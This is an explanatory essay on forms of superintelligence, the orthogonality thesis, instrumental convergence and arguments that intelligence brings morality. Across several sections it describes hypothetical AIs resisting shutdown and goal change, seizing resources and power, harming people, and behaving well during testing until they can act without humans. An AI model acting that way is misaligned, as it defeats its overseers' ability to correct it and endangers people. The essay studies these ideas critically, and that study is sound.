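# Forms a superintelligent mind could take, and how each relates to human values

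## What a superintelligence is and the ways one could differ from another

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. None exists yet. Chess programs beat every human player, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist could, but neither is a superintelligence because each does only one thing. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 as an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass people at intellectual work and help design even better machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later introduced much of the subject's vocabulary, especially in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

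The definition covers only ability. It doesn't specify whether a superintelligence would be one agent (something that chooses actions to pursue goals) or many, what goals it would have, or how it would treat people. Most disagreement about superintelligence is about these questions.

### How high the bar is

"Far exceeds" is vague, and *From AGI to ASI*, by a Google DeepMind team (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), makes a decent attempt to define it more precisely. The paper uses "AGI", artificial general intelligence, for a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for one that outperforms large organisations of experts. The comparison group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, which is roughly a whole research field or a large corporation. An ASI would reliably outdo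 such a group on virtually any task, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because, with modern tools, they might build a superintelligence and hand the problem to it.

Behind the yardstick lies a formal measure from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the report's own authors. It scores an agent on every computable task at once and gives simpler tasks more weight:

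Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ runs over all computable environments, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ, and V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect there. Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Genewein and colleagues use it to argue that intelligence lies on a continuum, with no reason to stop near the human level. The most important detail for questions about values is that the reward is part of the environment. An agent with a very high score is very good at getting whatever its environment rewards, but the score doesn't show what the agent would pursue in an environment that rewarded nothing in particular.

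AI systems in 2026 do some tasks extremely well, but they lack breadth by the DeepMind team's standard. The team's list of recent results includes a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum speed-ups, and the translation of a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks.

The same report allows a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, or running copies of a program. Today's language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, already work this way. The report sets its bar for superintelligence above the ability of large groups, partly to avoid defining where an individual ends and a collective begins. That works for measuring ability, but the distinction matters when asking what a superintelligence would value, because a million copies might share one goal or each have a different one.

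### Faster, more numerous or better

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A mathematician running as software at ten thousand times normal speed would finish a year's work in about fifty-three minutes. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds working together, and it improves when minds are added or better organised. An example would be a software company with ten million competent engineers who never lose track of each other's work. A quality superintelligence can do things that human minds can't do in practice, however fast or numerous they are, just as chimpanzees can't do algebra no matter how many of them try or how long they spend.

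Each form suits different work. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact online ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one. Firms and governments have the same weakness, reacting slowly despite having a great deal of knowledge. Bostrom doesn't think these differences would last, because a superintelligence of any form could eventually build the others.

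Digital minds also have advantages that bear on values as well as power. Anyone with the hardware can copy a program exactly, including everything it has learned, so the copies start out with the original's values and flaws. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, points out that copies begin to diverge as soon as they have different experiences, as twins do. But copies of one model can pool what they learn directly, down to the numerical adjustments that learning makes inside them, so a population of AIs could stay closer in outlook than any human group. Digital minds could also think much faster than people. According to Bostrom's figures in the reading guide, electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. A mind wouldn't automatically speed up by that much, but even a small fraction of that speedup would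 leave people very little time to notice a mistake and step in.

### A small cluster in a large space

People judge minds by the ones they have met, nearly all of them human. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) asks readers to imagine a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a "small and fairly tight cluster". The political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would be close together in this space, however different they seem, because their brains have the same layers, types of neuron and chemistry. The philosopher Aaron Sloman had proposed mapping such a space in 1984. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, later drew the map with humans as a tiny circle, all biological life as a slightly larger one, and minds in general filling the rest.

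The picture of a vast space of possible minds is a sound warning against projecting human motives onto machines, but it is weak evidence about what AI will be like. The size of the space depends on what counts as a difference. Yampolskiy proves that the space is infinite by taking a mind whose favourite number is N, making a copy whose favourite number is N+1, and so on. The proof works, but those minds would differ little in how they affect people. Even if the space contains very strange minds, that doesn't show anyone will build one, because engineers don't pick designs at random.

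*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) places real systems on maps of this kind, from slime moulds and insect swarms to robots and human-chatbot pairs. The systems form clusters with large empty regions between them, which the paper attributes to accidents of evolution, physical constraints and the limits of current design. Positions on at least one of the maps are relative rather than measured, so the shape of the gaps supports only weak conclusions. Still, the explanation suggests that it is more useful to ask which parts of the space a given way of making minds can reach than how big the space is.

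A mind can also be far from the human cluster in several ways. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI may be "alien" in its abilities, in its goals, or in producing ideas that people would never have thought of but can follow once they hear them. These differences can easily occur separately. For example, a machine could be far beyond people in ability and want something as ordinary as a tidy inbox. The paper adds a stronger possibility, that a model uses distinctions for which humans have no concept, but it treats whether trained models contain such distinctions as an open empirical question. If a goal depended on one, nobody could properly compare it with a human goal.

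### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. When someone saves money to visit a sister, the sister's company is the final goal and the money is an instrumental one. Arguments about a superintelligence's goals tend to conflate four questions, though answering one rarely settles another: how many agents there are, whether they developed alone or among others, where their values came from, and whether those values change as intelligence grows.

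AI minds are hard to count. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether seventeen instances of Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, are one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. But simultaneous instances of the same character can hold contradictory beliefs, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) observes. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes work that distinguishes six coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI self, among them the weights (the numbers that training produces), the single instance, the character and the whole lineage of models. For questions about values, counting by goals seems best. Bostrom suggested something close to this in 2012 for populations of software agents that swap memories and skills so freely that bodies and personalities are no longer useful units.

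The number of minds also does not determine the number of powers at the top. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can control the main features of its domain and fend off any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a machine, a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another. It may contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals. Its opposite is a multipolar world, in which several powerful agents persist and none can dictate to the rest.

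A socially embedded mind is one that formed among other agents who responded to it and that still depends on them. Bostrom remarks that an alien from an intelligent social species might well feel loyalty to its group, resent free-riders and care about its reputation, while an artificial mind need not have any of these feelings. Whether a mind formed in company depends on its history, not on how many other minds are around it now. A thousand programs that each learned by solving puzzles in isolation have no experience of social life when someone first connects them. The last survivor of a civilisation is alone but grew up among others.

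A superintelligence's values can come from a designer who writes them in, a copied brain, a long process of selection, or training. The two main forms of training are imitative learning, which trains a system to predict and reproduce what people say or do, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes and lets the system find its own ways of getting them. Values that come from humans can still be bad, because some humans have had bad values.

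Superintelligences could also differ in how their values change. Bostrom argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to protect its present final goals, because a future self with other goals won't work towards them. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others can safely deal with it. Humans often seem content to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. A mind may revise its values by thinking, or the training that makes it smarter may alter them without the mind having any say. Discussions often blur these two processes.

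### Four imagined minds

Four cases, deliberately far apart, show how the answers combine.

| Imagined mind | How many agents | Alone or among others | Source of values | Change as intelligence grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone maximiser of one quantity | One | Alone | A designer, or an accident of training | None, if it guards its goal |
| Sped-up human emulation | One, or many copies | Among others at first, perhaps alone later | A particular person | Probably some drift |
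| Market of specialised agents | Many | Among others | Mixed, with whatever competition favours | Continual |
| Model trained on human writing | Depends how one counts | Learns from a record of others | Imitation, then reinforcement | Unknown |

The lone maximiser has only one final goal. Bostrom's examples are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi for ever, and making as many paperclips as possible. In 2012 he thought that such an AI would be easier to create than one with human-like values. His view was reasonable for goals that a programmer writes down, because "count the grains" is short and nobody can write out what kindness requires. It applies less well to systems that learn from human text, because they aren't given a written goal.

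A human emulation is a simulation of one person's brain, detailed enough that the program thinks as the person did. Bostrom expects it might inherit the person's motives too, and warns that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Human emulation is a long way off. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts an adult fruit fly at about 140,000 neurons, a mouse at 70 million and a human at 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly. Researchers can simulate entire small nervous systems and simplified brains at mammalian scale, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, but a simplified brain does not reproduce a particular person's mind. The case is still worth considering because it keeps human values and changes almost everything around them. An emulation running at ten thousand times normal speed would wait about a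 week for a friend's one-minute reply, so someone who grew up among people would, in effect, be living without them.

In the market, specialised agents trade services and together form a collective superintelligence, though none of them need be superintelligent alone. The market may have no final goal of its own, only its members' goals and the pressure on them to cover their costs. It could exist in a multipolar world, or inside a singleton that enforces contracts but otherwise doesn't interfere.

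The model trained on human writing is the only one of the four minds that closely resembles systems now in use. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers make such systems. In pre-training, a network learns to predict text, and to do that well it has to model the people and characters in the text. Post-training then strengthens one of those characters, the helpful assistant whom users meet. On this account, the assistant's psychology is therefore roughly human, even though the network's structure isn't. When researchers began a reply from Claude Opus 4 with words about a secret goal, the model continued by naming paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training rewarded any such goal. More likely, the network drew on stories about rogue AI, in which case the lone maximiser is one of the characters the fourth mind can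 play.

It is not known how complete this account is. On one view, the network only runs the character, while on another it has aims of its own and uses the character as a mask. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the idea, adds that longer and heavier post-training may make future systems less like any character in the training text. That is why the column on change contains "unknown".

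### Knowing what people value and caring about it

All four minds, if superintelligent, would understand human values well. The paperclip maker would need to, at least to predict how people will respond to the paperclips. Understanding a value means being able to say what it requires in a given case, while being moved by it means that the value shapes what one does. *Orthogonality*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of an alien that could learn to work out which jokes humans find funny without ever being amused. The same distinction underlies the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

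Current language models show a modest version of the gap between knowing or professing values and acting on them. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice dilemmas built from Reddit posts, with each option expressing a different value. Four leading models identified the option that best fitted a named value 88.7% of the time. But across ten models, the values professed on a questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with those expressed in their choices. Among 47 people the correlation was 0.41, so the mismatch isn't unique to machines. Because nothing was at stake in these choices, the study can't show what a model would do when something is. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) comes a little closer to conduct by examining the dialogue that models write in 4,941 scenarios. The gap between professed values and behaviour remained even when the models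 reasoned explicitly beforehand, and rewriting the finished dialogue narrowed it more than steering the reasoning did.

Understanding can still affect motive. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants that an AI can know what "honesty" means without being motivated by it. But he points out that language models acquire concepts like honesty very early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. By contrast, evolution could not make humans desire genetic fitness itself, because for most of history no human had the concept.

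Carlsmith also distinguishes two kinds of motivation. A consequentialist agent, as the term is used here, picks actions by their expected effect on outcomes it wants. Another agent may refuse certain actions, such as deceiving people or seizing power, without sharing anyone's picture of a good future. He thinks safety will depend a good deal on such refusals, and that they leave more room for error than a plan for the whole future does.

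### What "human values" can mean

Researchers who try to give AI human values rarely say what those values are. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject and counted 79% that never defined values, 82% that used preferences as a stand-in, and 91% that named no particular group whose values should count. The sample is skewed towards preferences, because every paper in it cites at least one of four well-known works on training AI from human feedback or on building helpful assistants. Some of the judgments were also unreliable; for example, the readers agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing. The reliance on preferences is too large for such disagreement to explain.

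People's preferences are the easiest thing to collect, but they are often ill-informed, prejudiced or in conflict with one another. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats them as evidence about what an AI should do, not as the final standard. A more demanding meaning of "human values" is what people would endorse on reflection. In the procedure that the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, people go back and forth between general principles and judgments about particular cases, revising either until they fit. Different people may well reach different conclusions this way, and a single moderate answer from an AI can then hide that human judgments fall into several incompatible groups.

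"Human values" can also mean moral dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in morally relevant ways, such as honesty or care. An emulation of a kind but muddled person would have these dispositions from the start, but its wishes for the world might not survive reflection. The different meanings of "human values" can conflict even in small matters. An assistant that won't tell a white lie to protect a surprise party is being honest, but it is also frustrating what its user wants and would probably still want after thinking it over.

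## The view that any goal can go with any level of intelligence

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals are, in Bostrom's wording from 2012, "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", at least in principle. On a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, nearly every point would be a possible agent. If the thesis is right, a machine clever enough to outwit humanity could still care only about making paperclips. People find this lone maximiser the hardest of the four imagined minds to believe in, because they expect such a clever machine to notice that paperclips aren't worth the trouble.

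### Intelligence as skill at finding means

The argument starts from Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out which means lead to which ends. A planner with this skill takes a goal as given and searches for actions that achieve it, and the search works the same way whether or not the goal is worthwhile. Someone who can run a hospital's supply chain could use the same talent to run a smuggling ring. More of this skill makes an agent better at achieving its goals without affecting which goals it has.

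Bostrom's argument depends heavily on defining intelligence as skill at planning. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains as anyone would, except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom doesn't need to decide whether it is, because the man could still be a superb planner, and planning ability determines how much an agent can affect the world. He treats morality in the same way. There may be moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them, but grasping them might take some faculty other than skill at planning, and a machine could lack it. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a machine able to threaten humanity would need a broader intelligence that could also examine its own goals.

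David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, learning alone would never give a machine a new motive. But Bostrom's thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Moral beliefs might provide some motivation by themselves, but a strong enough desire for paperclips might always outweigh it. A very intelligent mind might also never form those beliefs.

### Goals that no builder could give a machine

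Armstrong points out in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be less capable won't stay capable for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any mind that had it. Armstrong sets such cases aside and defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is of manageable complexity and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

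Armstrong argues mainly by working out what someone who denies this view would have to believe. Suppose no highly intelligent agent could have some goal, such as making paperclips. Then a human society with a million years, vast resources and every incentive would still fail to build an effective paperclip maker, and so would any alien society. Neither training by reward nor evolution could produce such an agent. The society couldn't even pursue paperclips itself, because a society organised around paperclips would be an intelligent agent with that goal. Armstrong thinks this last consequence contradicts everything we know about human nature, and it's hard to disagree, since people will make almost anything if they are paid or threatened enough.

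He adds an argument from oracles, which are superintelligent systems that only answer questions. Someone with an oracle could connect it to a modest AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI would query the oracle about the results of each possible action, then take the one that led to the most paperclips. Together the two would be a superintelligence with a paperclip goal. Someone who denies the thesis therefore has to say that oracles are impossible. But every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions, so somehow only minds with the right goals could have this ability.

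Armstrong makes a strong case against the idea that all superintelligences would end up with one of a few goals. Builders who knew of this tendency would try to prevent it, so the idea requires that they always fail. His case is weaker against the more modest idea that people could never build a superintelligence with certain kinds of goals. He says his arguments don't prove the thesis for machines people could actually make.

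### As hard as the goal and no harder

Yudkowsky gives his version of the claim in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, and they'd remember to eat, do research and open mines along the way. How many paperclips a plan would yield is a question of fact. If one mind can answer it for pay, another could answer it because it wants paperclips for their own sake.

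The weak form of Yudkowsky's thesis is that such an agent is possible. The strong form is that the agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything, because its thinking need only be as difficult as the goal requires. Some goals are impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, but making paperclips is easy. The strong form would be false if, for instance, a paperclip maker needed a blind spot to avoid noticing that its work was pointless, and the blind spot made it less capable than a mind that did the same work for pay.

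The entry also checks whether its own arguments prove too much. If the space of minds is so large that some mind in it must love paperclips, then some mind in it must also believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Such a mind may exist, but it would keep making errors in arithmetic, so the size of the space shows very little about whether either mind could be capable. The better argument is that wanting paperclips doesn't make a mind's predictions worse the way a false belief about arithmetic would.

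In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said the voters' 99% confidence was far too high if the thesis covers even the most efficient minds possible. He thought human values were more likely than paperclip-making to be a goal that such a mind couldn't have. For example, perhaps only goals about a system's own inputs, such as a reward signal, can stay stable in a powerful AI. He thought most of the plausible ways for the thesis to fail would be bad for humans, whereas people who hope it is false usually expect intelligence to bring kindness.

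### Possible, easy or likely

Bostrom's definition and Armstrong's list of consequences make a good case that a superintelligence with a worthless goal is possible. The story of the aliens supports a stronger claim, that thinking about how to reach such a goal is no harder than thinking about how to reach a good one. It doesn't show that giving a machine a worthless goal is as easy as giving it a good one, since the difficulty of each depends on the methods people use. None of the arguments show that anyone is likely to build such a machine.

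A forecast of danger needs a claim about which goals are likely, not just which are possible. The thesis's defenders mostly accept this when they are being careful. Arbital's entry leaves open what AI researchers will want to build. Armstrong expects designers to aim for a narrow range of goals, and thinks the thesis matters to them mainly as a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good ones. But the word "orthogonal" makes it easy to confuse possibility with likelihood. Many readers take it to mean "uncorrelated", which suggests that a superintelligence's goal would be effectively random. Few random goals leave room for people, so disaster then looks nearly certain.

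It is a mistake to infer that disaster is likely just because any goal can go with any level of intelligence. Physics allows bridge designs that would collapse, but that is almost no evidence about how many bridges fall down, because engineers choose the design. Training likewise shapes an AI's goals, though the comparison makes AI look a little safer than it is, since engineers have had centuries to learn how bridges fail. Someone who predicts disaster must argue that developers will probably fail to instil decent goals, and that an AI with bad goals would do great harm in pursuing them. The usual argument for the second claim is instrumental convergence.

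### Why different goals can lead to the same plan

Suppose one agent wants paperclips and another wants poems. Each can make 10 units now, or first acquire an automated factory that will yield 1,000 units with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. The expected yield from the factory is

0.9 × 1,000 = 900

which is far more than 10, so both agents go for the factory. An observer who knew nothing about their tastes could have predicted it. If there is only one factory they will compete for it, although neither has anything against the other's goal.

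Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An agent that wants to make paperclips, for example, has a reason to survive because it can't make them if it no longer exists. Arbital's example of keeping goals unchanged is that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to murder people. The paperclip maker would likewise refuse a pill that made it kind.

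The paperclip maximiser combines both theses. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces the example to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. The machine wouldn't hate people, but it could have reason to harm them, because they might switch it off and their bodies contain atoms it could use. Even a modest goal may not be safe. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as doing so didn't interfere with anything else it cared about.

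Whether an agent seeks more resources depends on that condition and on the kind of goal it has. Suppose an agent facing the factory choice wants at least ten poems and has no use for an eleventh. Writing them now is certain to succeed, while going for the factory succeeds only nine times in ten, so the agent writes its ten poems. Bostrom also allows for situations in which expansion isn't worthwhile, such as when an agent lacks the technology to gather resources efficiently or when rivals have already taken them.

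### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow thinks such exceptions are a sign of a deeper problem. Something can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values the time more. If an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to build better technology would delay the milk.

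To test the thesis in general, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random. Her desires assign a value to each complete history of the world. He makes three assumptions about the draw: no history has a higher expected value than another, values above and below the average are equally probable, and the value of one history gives no information about the value of any other. He then proves that, for any two options in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, because every set of desires that favours one option has an equally probable mirror image that favours the other.

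On this approach, the factory no longer has special appeal. Ten handwritten poems and a thousand factory-made ones are two different histories, and Sia might dislike factories. The original example worked because both agents were sure to want more of their product.

Gallow does find three biases in Sia, an imagined superintelligent agent, that hold even when her desires are random. She is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many simple cases, she is also more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. Suppose she can take whichever of two prizes she prefers if she keeps her desires, but will certainly take the first if she changes them. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping her desires, so if the values of the outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, there is a two-in-three chance that the best outcome is one of those.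 Third, she is more likely to choose acts that leave her more choices later. If she is offered five prizes, one a day, and can accept only one, the first is her favourite just one time in five, so she usually waits.

A bias towards having choices can work against survival. If playing Russian roulette leads to further choices and declining doesn't, Sia will tend to play. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but gives at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

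### Replies to Gallow

Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* online, and readers raised two objections that seem right. One is that his symmetry result compares whole plans, while instrumental convergence is about first steps. Suppose Sia has ten possible plans and nine of them begin with acquiring the factory. Even if she is equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair, her favourite of the ten will probably begin with acquiring the factory. Gallow replied that having more such plans does make Sia more likely to choose one, but that they also tend to leave more to chance, which makes her less likely to choose them. He had no idea which effect would be larger.

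The other objection is that an agent's values for different histories shouldn't be treated as independent. Any realistic mind would value two nearly identical worlds about equally. In that case, small actions hardly affect how satisfied an agent is, and the ability to make large changes becomes more useful. Gallow answered that he had used the most natural distribution he could think of, and asked critics for a better one. One commenter suggested that the only distribution that isn't arbitrary is the one that actual AI training produces. That seems correct, but it means philosophers can no longer settle the question by proof.

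Tarsney takes up the challenge more formally. He models an agent that faces a tree of choices and chance events and always maximises expected utility, and he measures a position by the best expected utility available from it. If the agent can reach from one position everything it could reach from another, and more, then the first position is at least as good whatever the agent wants. In that sense power is useful for almost any goal. But when each position offers something the other lacks, the ranking depends on the agent's goals, and knowing that power is useful doesn't help to predict the choice. Tarsney therefore finds some truth in instrumental convergence but perhaps limited use for prediction. He thinks it predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because that position offers almost everything any other does. The argument is therefore most relevant to a superintelligence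 without rivals, and much less relevant to an ordinary software agent choosing between two jobs.

Some philosophers question particular steps in the argument. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support the dangerous conclusion. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, challenge the claim that agents have reason to protect their goals, which Gallow had thought the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. They argue that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. This may be right about what rationality requires, but it's less reassuring about a paperclip maximiser, which still wants paperclips when it decides whether to change its goal and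 can foresee how many it would lose.

### From wanting power to catastrophe

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that writers often treat as one: power would help many agents reach their goals, many agents would pursue it, and they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the last supports a forecast of catastrophe. More money would help Thorstad, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone forecasting catastrophe therefore has to show that an AI would care so little about anything else that it would be willing to take over the world to reach its goals.

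Proving that an AI's goals will be imperfect doesn't prove that it will be dangerous, because imperfection comes in degrees. An AI that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned but harmless. Thorstad discusses a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI ordered to find a quick cure for cancer gives everyone tumours so that it can run trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this if it were a superintelligence with that sole aim. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This answer is evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally. It is much weaker evidence of how a model would act, because refusing in a conversation has no consequences for the model, and models' professed values often differ from the ones they act on.

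Thorstad shows that the leading arguments leave a gap, but he doesn't show that AI will be safe. The gap closes if training produces an agent that wants one thing without limit and can take control. The orthogonality thesis is not about AI development, so it doesn't establish whether training would produce such an agent.

### When other agents punish a goal

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes surroundings in which having a certain goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. In its example, a paperclip maximiser reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to consider their wishes, but they would have no reason to believe it, because once it was safe it would gain by breaking the promise. So it rewrites itself to care equally about paperclips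 and what the programmers want, and makes its code easy to inspect.

An invented example shows why this can be rational. Suppose the programmers would let a pure paperclip maximiser run with probability 0.1, and it would then make 1,000 paperclips. They would certainly let the rewritten version run, and it would make 500. The expected totals are 100 without the rewrite and 500 with it, so the change serves the original goal. For this to work, the AI must care how others treat it, and they must be able to see its goals at least in part, because an AI that could fake the change would do better still by keeping its original goal.

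Miller and colleagues use the case to distinguish a strong thesis from a weak one. The strong thesis is that more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. The weak thesis requires only that they can go together in some environment. The example refutes the strong thesis but not the weak one. Bostrom wrote "in principle" and listed social pressure among the reasons an agent might change its goals, so he probably meant something closer to the weak thesis.

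The example still matters for what AIs would be like in practice, but it isn't very reassuring. If one AI is far more powerful than everything around it, nobody can punish it for its goals and, according to the paper, the full thesis applies. If many AIs compete at the edge of survival, they converge on nearly the same goals, those best suited to influencing their rivals. Such competition would erode a concern for human welfare as readily as a desire to make paperclips. Other critics argue that a mind's goals are entangled with the concepts it thinks in, so the two can't vary freely as the mind grows.

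### Understanding morality without being moved by it

If the orthogonality thesis is right even in its weak form, a mind could understand morality completely and not care. Miller and colleagues imagine a person arguing with a paperclip maximiser that is about to take them apart. Pointing out an arithmetical error in the machine's plan might save the person's life, because its goal depends on the plan working. Moral arguments wouldn't, even if the machine followed every step and could predict which arguments would persuade a human. It would spare the person only if it concluded that doing so would eventually lead to more paperclips.

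The view doesn't require morality to be a matter of taste. Arbital's entry describes the paperclip-making machine as working only on factual questions about what produces paperclips. The machine has no rival theory of what is good, and its behaviour is not evidence for or against anyone's theory. The view conflicts with only one kind of moral realism, which holds that the right thing to do must motivate every mind that understands it.

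If the thesis is right, good values would have to come from somewhere other than intelligence. The thesis is hopeful in one respect, because it implies that a superintelligence could care about people. But if an attempt to build one that did failed, the machine's values wouldn't improve just because it got smarter. Good behaviour during testing wouldn't prove that the attempt had succeeded, either. Bostrom points out that a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might serve people faithfully until it expected to calculate more digits without them.

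## The view that greater intelligence leads to moral conduct

Moral convergence is the claim that sufficiently intelligent minds would come to share moral beliefs and act on them. If it is true, a paperclip maximiser that became intelligent enough would lose interest in paperclips. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, suggest that many people assume something like this about AI without saying so. There are serious arguments for this assumption.

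The most natural argument for this view starts from people. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, but their general ability to reason has led them to conclude that strangers matter and that slavery is wrong. They can also question goals that others gave them. Müller and Cannon (2021) point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that someone brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and revise it. Working out what is worth doing looks like one more cognitive task at which a superintelligence would surpass people. It would be odd if a machine knew moral philosophy well enough to manipulate philosophers but never applied it to its own plans. Even Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that a superintelligence would answer ethical questions better than people do, to the extent that reasoning and evidence can answer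 them.

### Three premises

The simplest argument for this view has three premises: there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, a good enough reasoner would find them, and finding them would lead it to act on them. Häggström (2021) calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out.

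Specialists disagree about these premises. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Only about 41% favoured internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. If the two answers were unrelated, the share who favoured both would be

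0.65 × 0.41 ≈ 0.27

The true share is probably lower, since realists are, in Dung's view, more likely than others to reject internalism. The simple argument therefore relies on an unpopular combination of views, though a view's popularity doesn't establish how probable it is.

Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* defines a fundamental moral disagreement as one that would persist even if everyone involved were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the relevant non-moral facts. Many philosophers think that such disagreements would refute moral realism. Even if realism survived, they would be a problem for moral convergence, since two superintelligences could meet all of Hassan's conditions and still disagree. Ordinary arguments about abortion or eating meat don't show that fundamental disagreements exist, because the people arguing rarely meet those conditions.

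It is also possible that moral truths exist but reasoning can't discover them. Bostrom's point about superior moral thinking would not apply in that case, because a superintelligence would be better than people at following evidence, but there would be no evidence of those truths.

The premise about motivation faces the most familiar counterexamples. Psychopaths often know that other people consider their actions wrong, and they act anyway. Dung adds the example of an amoral genius, a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives others good ethical advice but feels no urge to follow it.

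Strict internalists usually answer that the professor doesn't sincerely judge anything to be wrong and only uses the word as other people use it. Dung replies that this answer makes internalism useless as a source of safety. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the internalist could still say that it never made a genuine moral judgement, but this wouldn't have prevented the deaths. Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

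Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's argument that psychopaths' cognitive deficits suggest that moral learning and other learning depend on each other. If Railton is right, developers might find it hard to remove a machine's sensitivity to moral considerations without making it worse at general problem solving. An immoral superintelligence would still be possible, but less likely.

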